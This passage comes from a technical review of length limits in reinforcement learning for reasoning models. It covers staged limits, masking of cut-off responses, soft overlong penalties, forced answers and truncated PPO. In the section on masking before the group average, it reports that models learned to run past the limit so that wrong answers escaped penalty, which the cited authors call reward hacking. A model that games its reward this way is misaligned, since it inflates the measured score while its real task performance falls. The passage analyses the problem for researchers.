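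The original model's worked solutions on GSM8K averaged only 258 tokens, so these experiments don't show how the same schedule would affect 10,000-token traces with repeated checks and restarts.

### Where shortening starts to cost accuracy

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length* looked for the response length below which accuracy falls. It kept the hard limit at 16,000 tokens, which fewer than 10% of responses exceeded at the start, and varied the strength of the soft penalties. Its results therefore describe the effect of average length rather than the effect of the limit.

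In most of its tests, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. Qwen3-4B-Base showed this most clearly on the 2024 AIME, where it scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response and 19.5% with more than 12,000 and no penalty. Raising the test limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens didn't remove the pattern in the 1.5B model, so cut-offs at test time don't explain it. But on the 2025 AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests, two of the three models kept improving up to the longest responses they produced. The best length for hard problems may therefore be longer than any in the experiment.

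The paper also measured how often a model's most common answer to a problem was correct. This kept rising with length even where the accuracy of single responses had leveled off or begun to fall. Suppose a model with short traces has the right most common answer on 60% of problems and gives it 90% of the time, while one with long traces has it on 70% and gives it 75% of the time. Counting only those answers, single responses are correct 54% of the time with short traces and 52.5% with long ones. Short traces are therefore better for a user who samples once, and long traces are better for one who samples many times and takes the most common answer. DLER's lower score over an equal number of attempts is consistent with this.

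Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, propose using the correlation between response length and correctness as a warning sign during training. They calculate it within each group and average it over the batch. They interpret a negative correlation, which means correct responses tend to be shorter, as overthinking, and a positive one as underthinking. In their runs with length penalties, the correlation began negative and moved toward zero as responses shrank. Stronger penalties shortened responses sooner but lowered accuracy more for the same reduction in length.

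A negative correlation doesn't guarantee that cutting is safe, because the model may write a long response when it is stuck. The measure would be even less reliable under a tight hard limit. Cut-off responses are the longest in their group and all score zero, which makes the correlation negative whatever the quality of the reasoning. The correlation would also move toward zero as cut-offs became rarer. A trainer would need to calculate it from finished responses only.

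Wang and colleagues' own method adds a small incentive for the shortest correct response in each group. Its results on Qwen3-4B, averaged over seven mathematics tests, show that average length alone determines little.

| Training | Average length (tokens) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8,809 | 68.4% |
| GRPO without a length penalty | 5,689 | 69.5% |
| Push toward the shortest correct response | 4,716 | 71.3% |
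| Penalty relative to a fixed length | 4,712 | 66.3% |
| Penalty relative to the group (Kimi k1.5) | 2,993 | 60.3% |

The third and fourth rows have almost the same length, but their accuracy differs by 5 points. The length at which shortening starts to reduce accuracy therefore depends on the training method as well as the model and the problems. Wang and colleagues also found that lowering the maximum response length steadily reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on hard problems, and they cite this as evidence against truncation. Their test cuts responses off at a fixed point, so it is weak evidence about a model that has learned to finish within the limit.

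## Starting with a short limit and raising it

A short limit reduces accuracy most on hard problems, so some developers use one only at the start of training, when it discourages repetition and reduces the compute needed for each training step. They then raise the limit, the reverse of ThinkPrune's schedule, so that the model can earn rewards on problems that need longer traces. This works only if the model can lengthen its reasoning again after learning to shorten it.

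### DeepScaleR's three stages

Several later teams took this schedule from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a model that Luo, Tan and colleagues at Berkeley released in early 2025. The Berkeley team started from Distill-1.5B, the same small model whose reasoning ThinkPrune shortened, and trained it with an outcome reward on about 40,000 competition problems. Agentica's *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*, the team's documentation for the model, lists three training stages.

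| Length limit (tokens) | Training steps | Accuracy on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0 to 1,040 | 22.9% to 33% |
| 16,000 | 1,040 to 1,520 | 33% to 38% |
| 24,000 | from 1,520, for under 200 steps | 38% to 43% |

The documentation gives 43% as the result of the second stage but 38% as the start of the third. *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, which covers a later model from the same team, lists 33%, 38% and 43% for the three stages, so the table uses 38% for the second stage.

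The first stage probably improved the model's reasoning less than the table suggests. The original model scored 28.8% in the team's final evaluation, well above the 22.9% recorded at the start of training, most likely because the 8,000-token limit also applied to the scores recorded during that stage. If so, some of the ten-point rise came from the model finishing more of its answers within the limit.

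*FastCuRL* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Luo and colleagues chose the limits. Long responses from the original model often repeated themselves, so the team started with a limit of 8,000 tokens, which cut off more than 40% of responses. After about 1,000 steps the responses were growing again, and the team raised the limit to 16,000. They raised it again, to 24,000, when accuracy leveled off about 500 steps later.

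The finished model, DeepScaleR, still wrote less than the original. *SIRI* (Wen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested both on the 2024 AIME with a limit of 16,384 tokens. The original averaged 12,333 tokens and DeepScaleR averaged 8,585.

Luo and colleagues report that training DeepScaleR took 3,800 processor-hours on NVIDIA A100s and cost about $4,500. They estimate that using DeepSeek's recipe on a model this small, with a limit of at least 32,000 tokens for about 8,000 steps, would take at least 70,000 hours. The short limit explains only part of that 18-fold difference. DeepScaleR trained for less than a quarter as many steps, about 1,750 by Song and colleagues' count, and each step took about a quarter of the processor time. The first stage also sampled 8 responses per problem instead of 16, which roughly halves the computation in a step.

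Song and colleagues tried a much shorter first stage. They sorted the training problems by question length, because questions with many conditions tend to prompt repeated checking, and trained first on the shorter ones with an 8,000-token limit on responses. By about step 160, the limit was cutting off only about 10% of responses. They then raised it to 16,000 tokens and trained on the full set of problems. After two more stages and about 860 steps in total, their model matched DeepScaleR's 43.1% on the 2024 AIME. They changed the order of the problems as well as the limits, so the result doesn't show which change reduced the number of steps. It suggests that training can eliminate most cut-offs in far fewer than 1,040 steps.

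### Comparisons with a longer limit throughout

Luo et al. don't describe a run that used a 24,000-token limit from the start, so it's unclear from DeepScaleR's scores whether the short stage did harm. He et al. compared a constant limit with a raised one in two runs with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. One run had a limit of 16,000 tokens throughout, and the other had a limit of 8,000 until step 540 and 16,000 after that.

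Both runs leveled off at about 60% on the 2024 AIME. In the staged run, response length and accuracy began to rise as soon as the limit was raised, and accuracy caught up with the other run within about 500 steps. The staged run also saved about 100 training hours. Each accuracy figure came from 8 responses to each of 30 problems, so chance could hide a difference of a few points, but not a large, lasting loss.

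In a separate run, which produced Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, an 8,000-token stage cut the average AIME response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, while accuracy under a 32,000-token test limit stayed about the same. Length and accuracy rose together in the later stages, and the final model scored 69.8%. At the start of each stage, He and colleagues also discarded the problems the model had solved on every attempt in the previous stage, so the later stages concentrated on problems where extra tokens were more likely to earn a reward.

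In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), NVIDIA's researchers report that accuracy fell early in the 8,000-token stage and then recovered. Over the same period as the fall, average response length dropped from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 by around step 600. The researchers also compared training at 16,000 tokens with and without the earlier stage, and favored keeping it. They argue that a model that starts at 16,000 tokens never learns to compress its reasoning, and so makes poorer use of the longer limit.

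*MiroMind-M1* (2025) gives weaker support. Its 32-billion-parameter model, which also trained under rising limits, wrote much shorter responses than Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview with similar accuracy. But all the released Skywork-OR1 models also trained under staged limits, so the schedule alone can't explain the difference in length.

Raising the limit can make responses longer without making them more accurate. *R-Horizon* (2025) followed the Skywork recipe, with limits of 8,000, 16,000 and then 32,000 tokens. In the last stage, responses became much longer again, but accuracy hardly improved, either on single AIME problems or on prompts that combined two of them.

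### Shortening and lengthening in cycles

Wen and colleagues lowered and raised the limit several times in one run, which tests reversibility more directly. They used the same clipped reward as ThinkPrune, with a limit at step *t* of

$$L(t) = \frac{L_{\max} + L_{\min}}{2} + \frac{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}{2}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi t}{T}\right)$$

where *L*max is 16,384 tokens, *L*min is 8,192 and *T* is the number of steps in a cycle. With *T* = 640, the limit falls to 12,288 at step 160 and 8,192 at step 320, then climbs back to 16,384 by step 640.

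Distill-1.5B went through three cycles. At the end of the three shortening phases, it scored 33.3%, 38.1% and 40.4% on the 2024 AIME, with average response lengths of 8,065, 7,266 and 7,093 tokens. After the last lengthening phase, it scored 43.6% and its responses averaged 10,049 tokens.

Words that signal rechecking, such as "wait", became rarer each time the limit fell and more common each time it rose, in both correct and incorrect responses. The short limit evidently suppressed rechecking without eliminating it. Response length lagged behind changes in the limit by 100 to 200 steps, so a model must train under a new limit for some time before the limit's effect is clear.

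Lowering the limit faster did more temporary harm. When Wen and colleagues dropped it straight to 8,192 tokens, accuracy fell sharply and didn't recover while the limit stayed there. When they restored the full 16,384 tokens, length and accuracy rose substantially. Accuracy also fell more during shortening with cycles of 320 or 480 steps, which lower the limit faster, than with cycles of 640.

They compared the cycles with a schedule like DeepScaleR's, which raised the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens once.

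| Model and schedule | 2024 AIME: accuracy, tokens | 2025 AIME: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, one increase | 42.8%, 10,453 | 30.9%, 10,352 |
| 1.5B, repeated cycles | 43.6%, 10,049 | 32.2%, 9,739 |
| 7B, one increase | 57.6%, 9,983 | 40.8%, 10,705 |
| 7B, repeated cycles | 57.1%, 8,585 | 45.4%, 9,106 |

Repeated shortening did no visible harm, but it clearly improved accuracy only for the 7B model on the 2025 AIME. Both schedules include a short stage, and no run used a 16,384-token limit throughout. The tests also stopped at 16,384 tokens, so any damage to longer reasoning would not show up in the results.

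### GLM-4.5's lasting loss

The main evidence of lasting harm comes from *GLM-4.5* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The report compares two schedules on an experimental model smaller than GLM-4.5. One run had a limit of 64,000 tokens throughout, and the other worked up to 64,000 through shorter limits. In the early stages of the second run, responses became shorter and accuracy dropped. The final stage at 64,000 tokens didn't make up the loss, and the second run finished with lower accuracy than the first.

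Z.ai's researchers call the drop "irreversible". Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate example responses, had already prepared it to write 64,000-token responses, and they think the shorter limits made it "unlearn" this ability.

The evidence is one pair of training curves. The researchers don't specify the shorter limits or how they scored cut-off responses, so a zero reward probably caused the shortening, but this isn't confirmed. "Irreversible" is also too strong, because the model only failed to recover within one final stage, and longer training might have closed the gap. Even a slow recovery would be a drawback, however, because a short first stage is meant to save training time.

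Wen and colleagues published their results a month after *GLM-4.5*, and the two lead authors did the work as interns at Z.ai. People at the same company therefore saw a lasting loss in one setting and repeated recovery in another. The conflicting results are more likely to come from some important difference between the experiments than from one laboratory running them badly.

### When long reasoning comes back

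The starting models had learned to write at very different lengths. Distill-7B averaged about 12,500 tokens on AIME problems before He and colleagues trained it, so a limit of 16,000 restored most of the length it normally used. Z.ai's model had learned to write up to 64,000 tokens, so an early limit of 16,000 would have penalized every trace longer than a quarter of that.

Raising the limit removes the penalty on long responses but doesn't reward them. A long response gets a positive advantage only if the model still produces it and it succeeds where others in its group fail. Suppose 1% of responses to a hard problem are still long and correct. About 15% of groups of 16 will contain at least one. If the short stage has reduced the share to 0.01%, only about 0.16% of groups will, so the update will almost never have one to reinforce. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this limitation because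 it can teach long traces from examples.

Responses can also regain length gradually. If a 9,000-token response does slightly better than an 8,000-token one, training can favor it, and later favor 10,000 tokens over 9,000. The responses in the Skywork run may have grown this way. Gradual growth is less useful for an approach that needs 40,000 tokens before it produces any answer, because a trace that stops halfway gets no extra reward.

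The later stages need problems that require the added tokens. If the problems stay easy, short responses earn full reward, so the model has no incentive to write longer ones. Setlur and colleagues' curriculum raises difficulty together with the limit for this reason, and the filter in the Skywork run has a similar effect. In a separate experiment, Z.ai's researchers found that accuracy leveled off with moderately hard problems but kept rising when they switched to extremely hard ones, which the model failed in all 8 attempts but solved at least once in 512. They don't say how hard the problems were in the comparison of limits, so difficulty could have contributed to the failed recovery.

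The number of steps under the short limit may matter less than the model's condition when the limit rises. Models improved under higher limits after first stages of about 160, 540 and 1,040 steps. Ending the AceReason stage during its early drop would have started the next stage with a weakened model, although Wen and colleagues' results with an abrupt schedule suggest that raising the limit can sometimes repair this.

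The models in the favorable experiments may also have gained little from long traces. The open models that Setlur and colleagues tested generally gained little beyond about 16,000 tokens. A stage that suppresses longer traces won't lower such a model's score much, even if the model never writes them again. The same stage could lower the score more for a model that makes good use of 64,000 tokens.

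The evidence therefore suggests that the effects of a short limit are reversible for small distilled models whose traces on hard problems run to about 10,000 tokens, if they later train on suitably hard problems with a limit that allows traces of that length. For models already trained to write several times as much, the one direct comparison suggests the opposite. A developer with such a model could still save some computation by starting at a limit that cuts off few responses, and could check whether the model still produces its longest successful traces after the first stage. Average length is a poor guide because it can recover without accuracy improving, as it did in *R-Horizon*.

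## Other ways to treat responses that hit the limit

Raising the length limit during training reduces the number of cut-off responses, but each one still receives zero reward. A trainer can instead change how cut-off responses contribute to training. Several of these changes weaken the incentive to answer too soon, but excluding cut-off responses from the update can teach a model not to stop at all.

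### Leaving cut-off responses out

Masking, also called overlong filtering, keeps cut-off responses from changing the model. *DAPO* argues that sound reasoning should not be penalized just for its length. The trace that stops at 466 in the counting problem is an example of such reasoning.

DAPO tested masking on Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose base model. Plain GRPO reached 30% on the 2024 AIME, masking raised this to 36%, and four further changes brought it to 50%. DAPO added the changes one at a time, starting with masking, so the six-point gain measures masking's effect on plain GRPO, which may differ from its effect in the full system.

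### Masking before or after the group average

He and colleagues compared two kinds of masking with no masking. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a limit of 8,000 tokens and groups of 16 responses. One mask removes cut-off responses before computing the group's average:

$$A_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{r_i - \text{mean}(F)}{\text{std}(F)} & \text{if response } i \text{ finished} \\ 0 & \text{if it was cut off} \end{cases}$$

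*F* contains the rewards of the finished responses only. The other mask computes the average over *R*, the rewards of the whole group, and only then sets the advantages of cut-off responses to zero:

$$A_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{r_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)} & \text{if response } i \text{ finished} \\ 0 & \text{if it was cut off} \end{cases}$$

The table applies both formulas to a group with 4 correct responses, 6 wrong ones and 6 cut-offs.

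| Mask | Correct | Wrong | Cut off | Sum over finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +3.46 |
| Before the average | +1.22 | −0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| After the average | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 | +3.46 |

When cut-off responses were masked before the average was computed, accuracy on finished responses kept rising, but the cut-off rate also rose and overall training accuracy fell. He et al. call this a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of getting better at the task.

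The flaw is that a response that never ends is never penalized. In the example, a trace with a 20% chance of being right has an expected advantage of −0.41 if it finishes and 0 if it runs into the limit. Running into the limit gives the higher expected advantage whenever the chance of being right is below the group's accuracy on finished responses, which is 40% here. This threshold rises as the model learns to finish mainly when it is likely to be right. If accuracy on finished responses goes from 70% to 80% while the share that finishes falls from 60% to 45%, the average reward over all responses drops from 0.42 to 0.36.

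Masking after the average leaves less incentive to run past the limit. The threshold is then the average reward of the whole group, here 25%, and the update still favors finishing overall, as the last column shows. Consistent with this, the experiment's results fell between those of the other two runs. Overall accuracy kept rising, but accuracy on finished responses fell sharply at first, as it did without a mask. With no mask, a truncated response is penalized as much as a wrong answer, so running past the limit is never better than finishing.

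Masking before the average also discards rare successes on hard problems. If one response in a group of 16 finishes correctly and the other 15 are cut off, the correct one is the only response left in the average, so its advantage is zero. Under the other two treatments, its advantage is +3.87.

When He and colleagues tested the models with a limit of 32,000 tokens, all three had the same accuracy on the 2024 AIME. They suggest that the rising cut-off rate may have held back the run that masked truncated responses before computing the average, because it left fewer responses in each update. The model trained without a mask used its tokens more efficiently and improved further once they raised the training limit, so they kept the zero reward for truncated responses. Protecting sound traces from the penalty apparently brought no lasting benefit in this setting.

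### When masking helps

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reports a different result at an 8,000-token limit. NVIDIA's researchers compared training with and without masking in each of four mathematics stages, starting both runs in a stage from the same 7-billion-parameter model. Masking helped notably at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of responses were cut off at first, though the paper shows the benefit only as a curve. The benefit was smaller at 16,000 tokens and had almost disappeared at 24,000. At 32,000, the model trained without masking did better.

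| Test | Mask, 32,000-token test | No mask, 32,000-token test | Mask, 64,000-token test | No mask, 64,000-token test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2% | 71.4% | 72.4% | 73.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3% | 63.5% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1% | 48.0% | 45.7% | 48.7% |

The researchers attribute the advantage at 32,000 tokens to more concise responses. This fits the AIME results, where the gap shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.6 and 0.3 when the test limit doubles. But the AIME gaps are small enough that chance could explain them, since the paper gives a standard deviation of 0.7 points for a single AIME 2024 score. The gap of about 3 points on LiveCodeBench v6 is more convincing, but conciseness doesn't explain it, because the gap persists at the 64,000-token limit.

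Both runs in the last stage also started from a model that had trained with masking in the three earlier stages. The comparison therefore supports turning the mask off at the end, but doesn't show how a model would perform if it had never trained with masking.

The most plausible explanation for the pattern is that a short limit interrupts many sound traces, while a response still running at 32,000 tokens is more likely to be stuck. Masking therefore protects useful reasoning when the limit is short, but lets repetitive responses avoid a deserved penalty when it is long. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, found that a limit of 20,000 tokens mostly cut off repetitive or endless responses. Masking helped on tasks that need short or medium-length reasoning but did little on those that need long reasoning, and the models trained with it wrote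 longer responses. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, raising the test limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens barely changed a 1.5-billion-parameter model's cut-off rate, so most responses that exceeded the first limit also exceeded the second.

*rStar2-Agent* (2025), which describes a 14-billion-parameter model that runs code while it reasons, also found no benefit from masking. With masking, the share of overlong responses rose, and many of them were repetitive, so the team kept the penalty for truncated responses.

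This explanation doesn't settle the disagreement at 8,000 tokens. NVIDIA chose easy problems for that stage, most of which took DeepSeek-R1 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. A response that ran past 8,000 tokens on such a problem was probably more likely to be stuck than one in the Skywork run, so masking should have been less useful there. The two teams also started from different models and may have applied the mask at different points in the calculation. A trainer who uses a mask should track how often responses are cut off, because accuracy on finished responses can rise while the model is learning to run past the limit.

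### A penalty that grows before the limit

*DAPO* also proposes a soft overlong punishment, which lowers the reward gradually over the last part of the allowed length. For a response of |*y*| tokens, it adds this amount to the correctness reward:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\ \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\ -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

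*L*max is the hard limit of 20,480 tokens, and *L*cache is the width of the penalty zone, 4,096 tokens. The penalty therefore starts at 16,384 tokens. A response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the zone, so its penalty is (16,384 − 18,432)/4,096 = −0.5. DAPO scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong one −1, so with the penalty this response gets 0.5 if it is correct and −1.5 if it is wrong.

The sloped penalty encourages the model to finish before the hard limit. Even at 20,480 tokens, a correct answer scores 0, which is still better than the score for a short wrong answer. DAPO reports that adding the penalty to a system that already had masking and a higher cap on probability increases raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 38% to 41%.

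Inside the zone, however, another 1,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.24. Turning a wrong answer into a right one raises it by 2, so the extra work is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about 12 percentage points, which many final checks would not do.

The penalty can make short wrong answers more likely, as can the lower score that Tan and colleagues gave cut-off responses. If only cut-off responses reach the penalty zone, this happens when they outnumber correct answers by more than two to one. DAPO discards groups with no correct answer, which removes only the worst cases. Masking the cut-offs as well would create a different problem, because extending a wrong response from the penalty zone past the limit would then remove its penalty.

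### Scoring a forced answer

The software can also end the reasoning at the limit, make the model answer, and use that answer's score for training. Budget forcing ends reasoning in the same way at test time. *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the model 1,000 tokens for thinking and 1,000 for the solution. If the thinking reaches its limit, the software inserts the closing tag, the model writes a solution from what it has so far, and GRPO uses the solution's score as the reward.

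This changes the comparison between answering now and thinking on. If *q*′ is the accuracy of the forced answer, continuing earns

$$s\,r + (1 - s)\,q'$$

In the earlier example, an immediate guess was right 20% of the time, while a derivation had a 15% chance of finishing and, if it finished, a 90% chance of being right. If the forced answer is as accurate as the guess, continuing earns an average reward of 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.305, compared with 0.20 for answering immediately. Stopping early can therefore earn more only if further thinking would make the forced answer worse.

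However, the method now rewards guessing in the solution, because a forced answer that happens to be right gets a positive advantage whether or not the unfinished reasoning supports it. To examine where the improvement came from, Xu and colleagues combined one model's thinking with another's solution. They started from DeepScaleR-1.5B and tested on the 2024 AIME, with 500 tokens for thinking and 1,000 for the solution.

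| Thinking written by | Solution written by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Original model | 2.1% |
| Trained model | Original model | 3.5% |
| Original model | Trained model | 10.8% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 13.5% |

Most of the gain comes from the solution. Few AIME problems can be solved with 500 tokens of thinking, so the trained model must be either guessing better or continuing to reason inside the solution. The accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but the model's solutions on the AIME became slightly longer as the total budget shrank, which suggests that at least some reasoning moved into them.

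Forced answers also don't remove the pressure to write less. Without a tight limit at test time, the trained model used 32% fewer tokens on the AIME than the original, and its accuracy fell from 41.0% to 35.0%. The reward favors thinking that is useful within the first 1,000 tokens, and the model never practices thinking beyond that point during training. A second round with 3,000 tokens for thinking did not improve accuracy under that budget, which went from 27.9% to 26.7%. However, a 14-billion-parameter coding model used 37% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench with almost unchanged accuracy.

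*Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores forced answers at several points in the same trace. Its method, AnytimeReasoner, lets the model think for up to 8,000 tokens. The software then takes the first 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens of the trace, and the model writes four short answers from each. The reward is a weighted average of the answers' accuracy. With equal weights, different kinds of trace score as follows.

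| Trace | Accuracy at the four points | Average | Accuracy at 8,000 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the right answer at 3,000 tokens | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Reaches it at 7,000 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Reaches it at 3,000 and abandons it at 7,000 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Each token gets credit only for the forced answers that come after it, minus a baseline that depends partly on how accurate the earlier answers were. Tokens that turn a wrong answer into a right one therefore get the most credit. Tokens that repeat a settled answer get little, and tokens that turn a right answer into a wrong one lose reward.

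The early scores also change which solution methods training favors. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer half the time within 2,000 tokens, while a full derivation earns nothing before 7,000 tokens but is right 90% of the time at the full budget of 8,000. If the four points are weighted equally, the shortcut averages 0.50 and the derivation 0.225. Qi and colleagues prove that the average can't exceed full-budget accuracy if the model always extracts the best answer from its reasoning. They conclude that raising the average should raise full-budget accuracy too, but the proof doesn't guarantee this, since switching from the derivation to the shortcut raises the average and lowers full-budget accuracy.

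No such loss appeared in their experiments on Distill-1.5B. Scoring early answers shortened the thinking and improved accuracy at 8,000 tokens as well as at the smaller budgets. Length penalties on correct answers also shortened the thinking but lowered accuracy. However, a version that scored answers only at the full 8,000 tokens also beat GRPO at every budget, so much of the gain came from better training of the answers and less noisy advantages. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the improvement at the full budget was less consistent.

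### Estimating how the response would have ended

Unlike GRPO, PPO can apply Pardo and colleagues' correction for timeouts, because it has a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. *T2SPO* (2026), a method for training agents that act in turns, follows the same principle. It sets the future value to zero when the task actually ends and uses the predicted value when training interrupts the task.

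*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (Fan et al., 2025) applies the idea to long reasoning. Each response can run to 24,000 tokens, but the model writes at most 8,000 of them in each training step. An unfinished response stays in the batch and continues in the next step, while new problems replace the finished ones. The main model trains on the tokens it has just written, whether or not the response has ended.

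With no reward before the final answer and no discounting of later rewards, the calculation starts from the change in predicted success at each token:

$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

*V*(*s*) is the value model's prediction for the text so far. For a response interrupted after *l* tokens, the advantage of token *t* is

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \dots + \lambda^{\,l-t-1}\delta_{l-1}$$

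The last term needs a prediction for text that doesn't exist yet, so Fan and colleagues assume that one more token would leave the prediction unchanged, which makes the last change zero. Suppose the value model predicts a 60% chance of success before the sentence in the counting trace about still having to subtract the shared multiples, and 90% after it. The tokens in that sentence get a positive advantage even if the interruption comes right after them.

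The interruption distorts only a small part of the response. With λ at 0.95, a change in the value model's prediction adds only 0.6% of its size to the advantage estimate for a token 100 positions earlier. Estimates near the end are less reliable, so a trainer can leave the last tokens out of the update. *Partial advantage estimator for proximal policy optimization* (2023) had already proposed discarding late estimates from incomplete attempts because they are more biased. The value model trains only on finished responses and their real rewards, so its errors don't affect its training targets.

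Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, the method reached 61.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 60% for VAPO, an earlier PPO-based method, and 50% for DAPO. It matched ordinary PPO's accuracy in 60% less time. Its responses were longer than PPO's, which suggests that interrupting responses doesn't by itself train a model to write shorter ones. But PPO had a lower maximum of 20,000 tokens, which may explain part of the difference.

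Good updates depend on accurate predictions from the value model. If it overestimates the value of confident but empty text, training will reinforce that text until the finished responses correct the error. Responses are also still limited to 24,000 tokens, and one with no answer by then would still score zero.

| Treatment | What it encourages | Known or likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | Finishing within the limit | Penalizes sound traces and can favor early guesses |
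| Mask before the group average | Being right when the response finishes | The cut-off rate climbs, and lone successes can produce no update |
| Mask after the group average | Finishing, but with no penalty for running on | Wrong traces can still escape by not ending |
| Soft overlong punishment | Finishing before the penalty zone | Can make short wrong answers more likely |
| One forced answer | Useful reasoning early in the trace | Rewards lucky guesses from unfinished reasoning |
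| Several forced answers | Reaching a correct answer early | Can favor a quick method over a more accurate slow one |
| Estimated value | Steps that raise predicted success | Depends on the accuracy of a second model |
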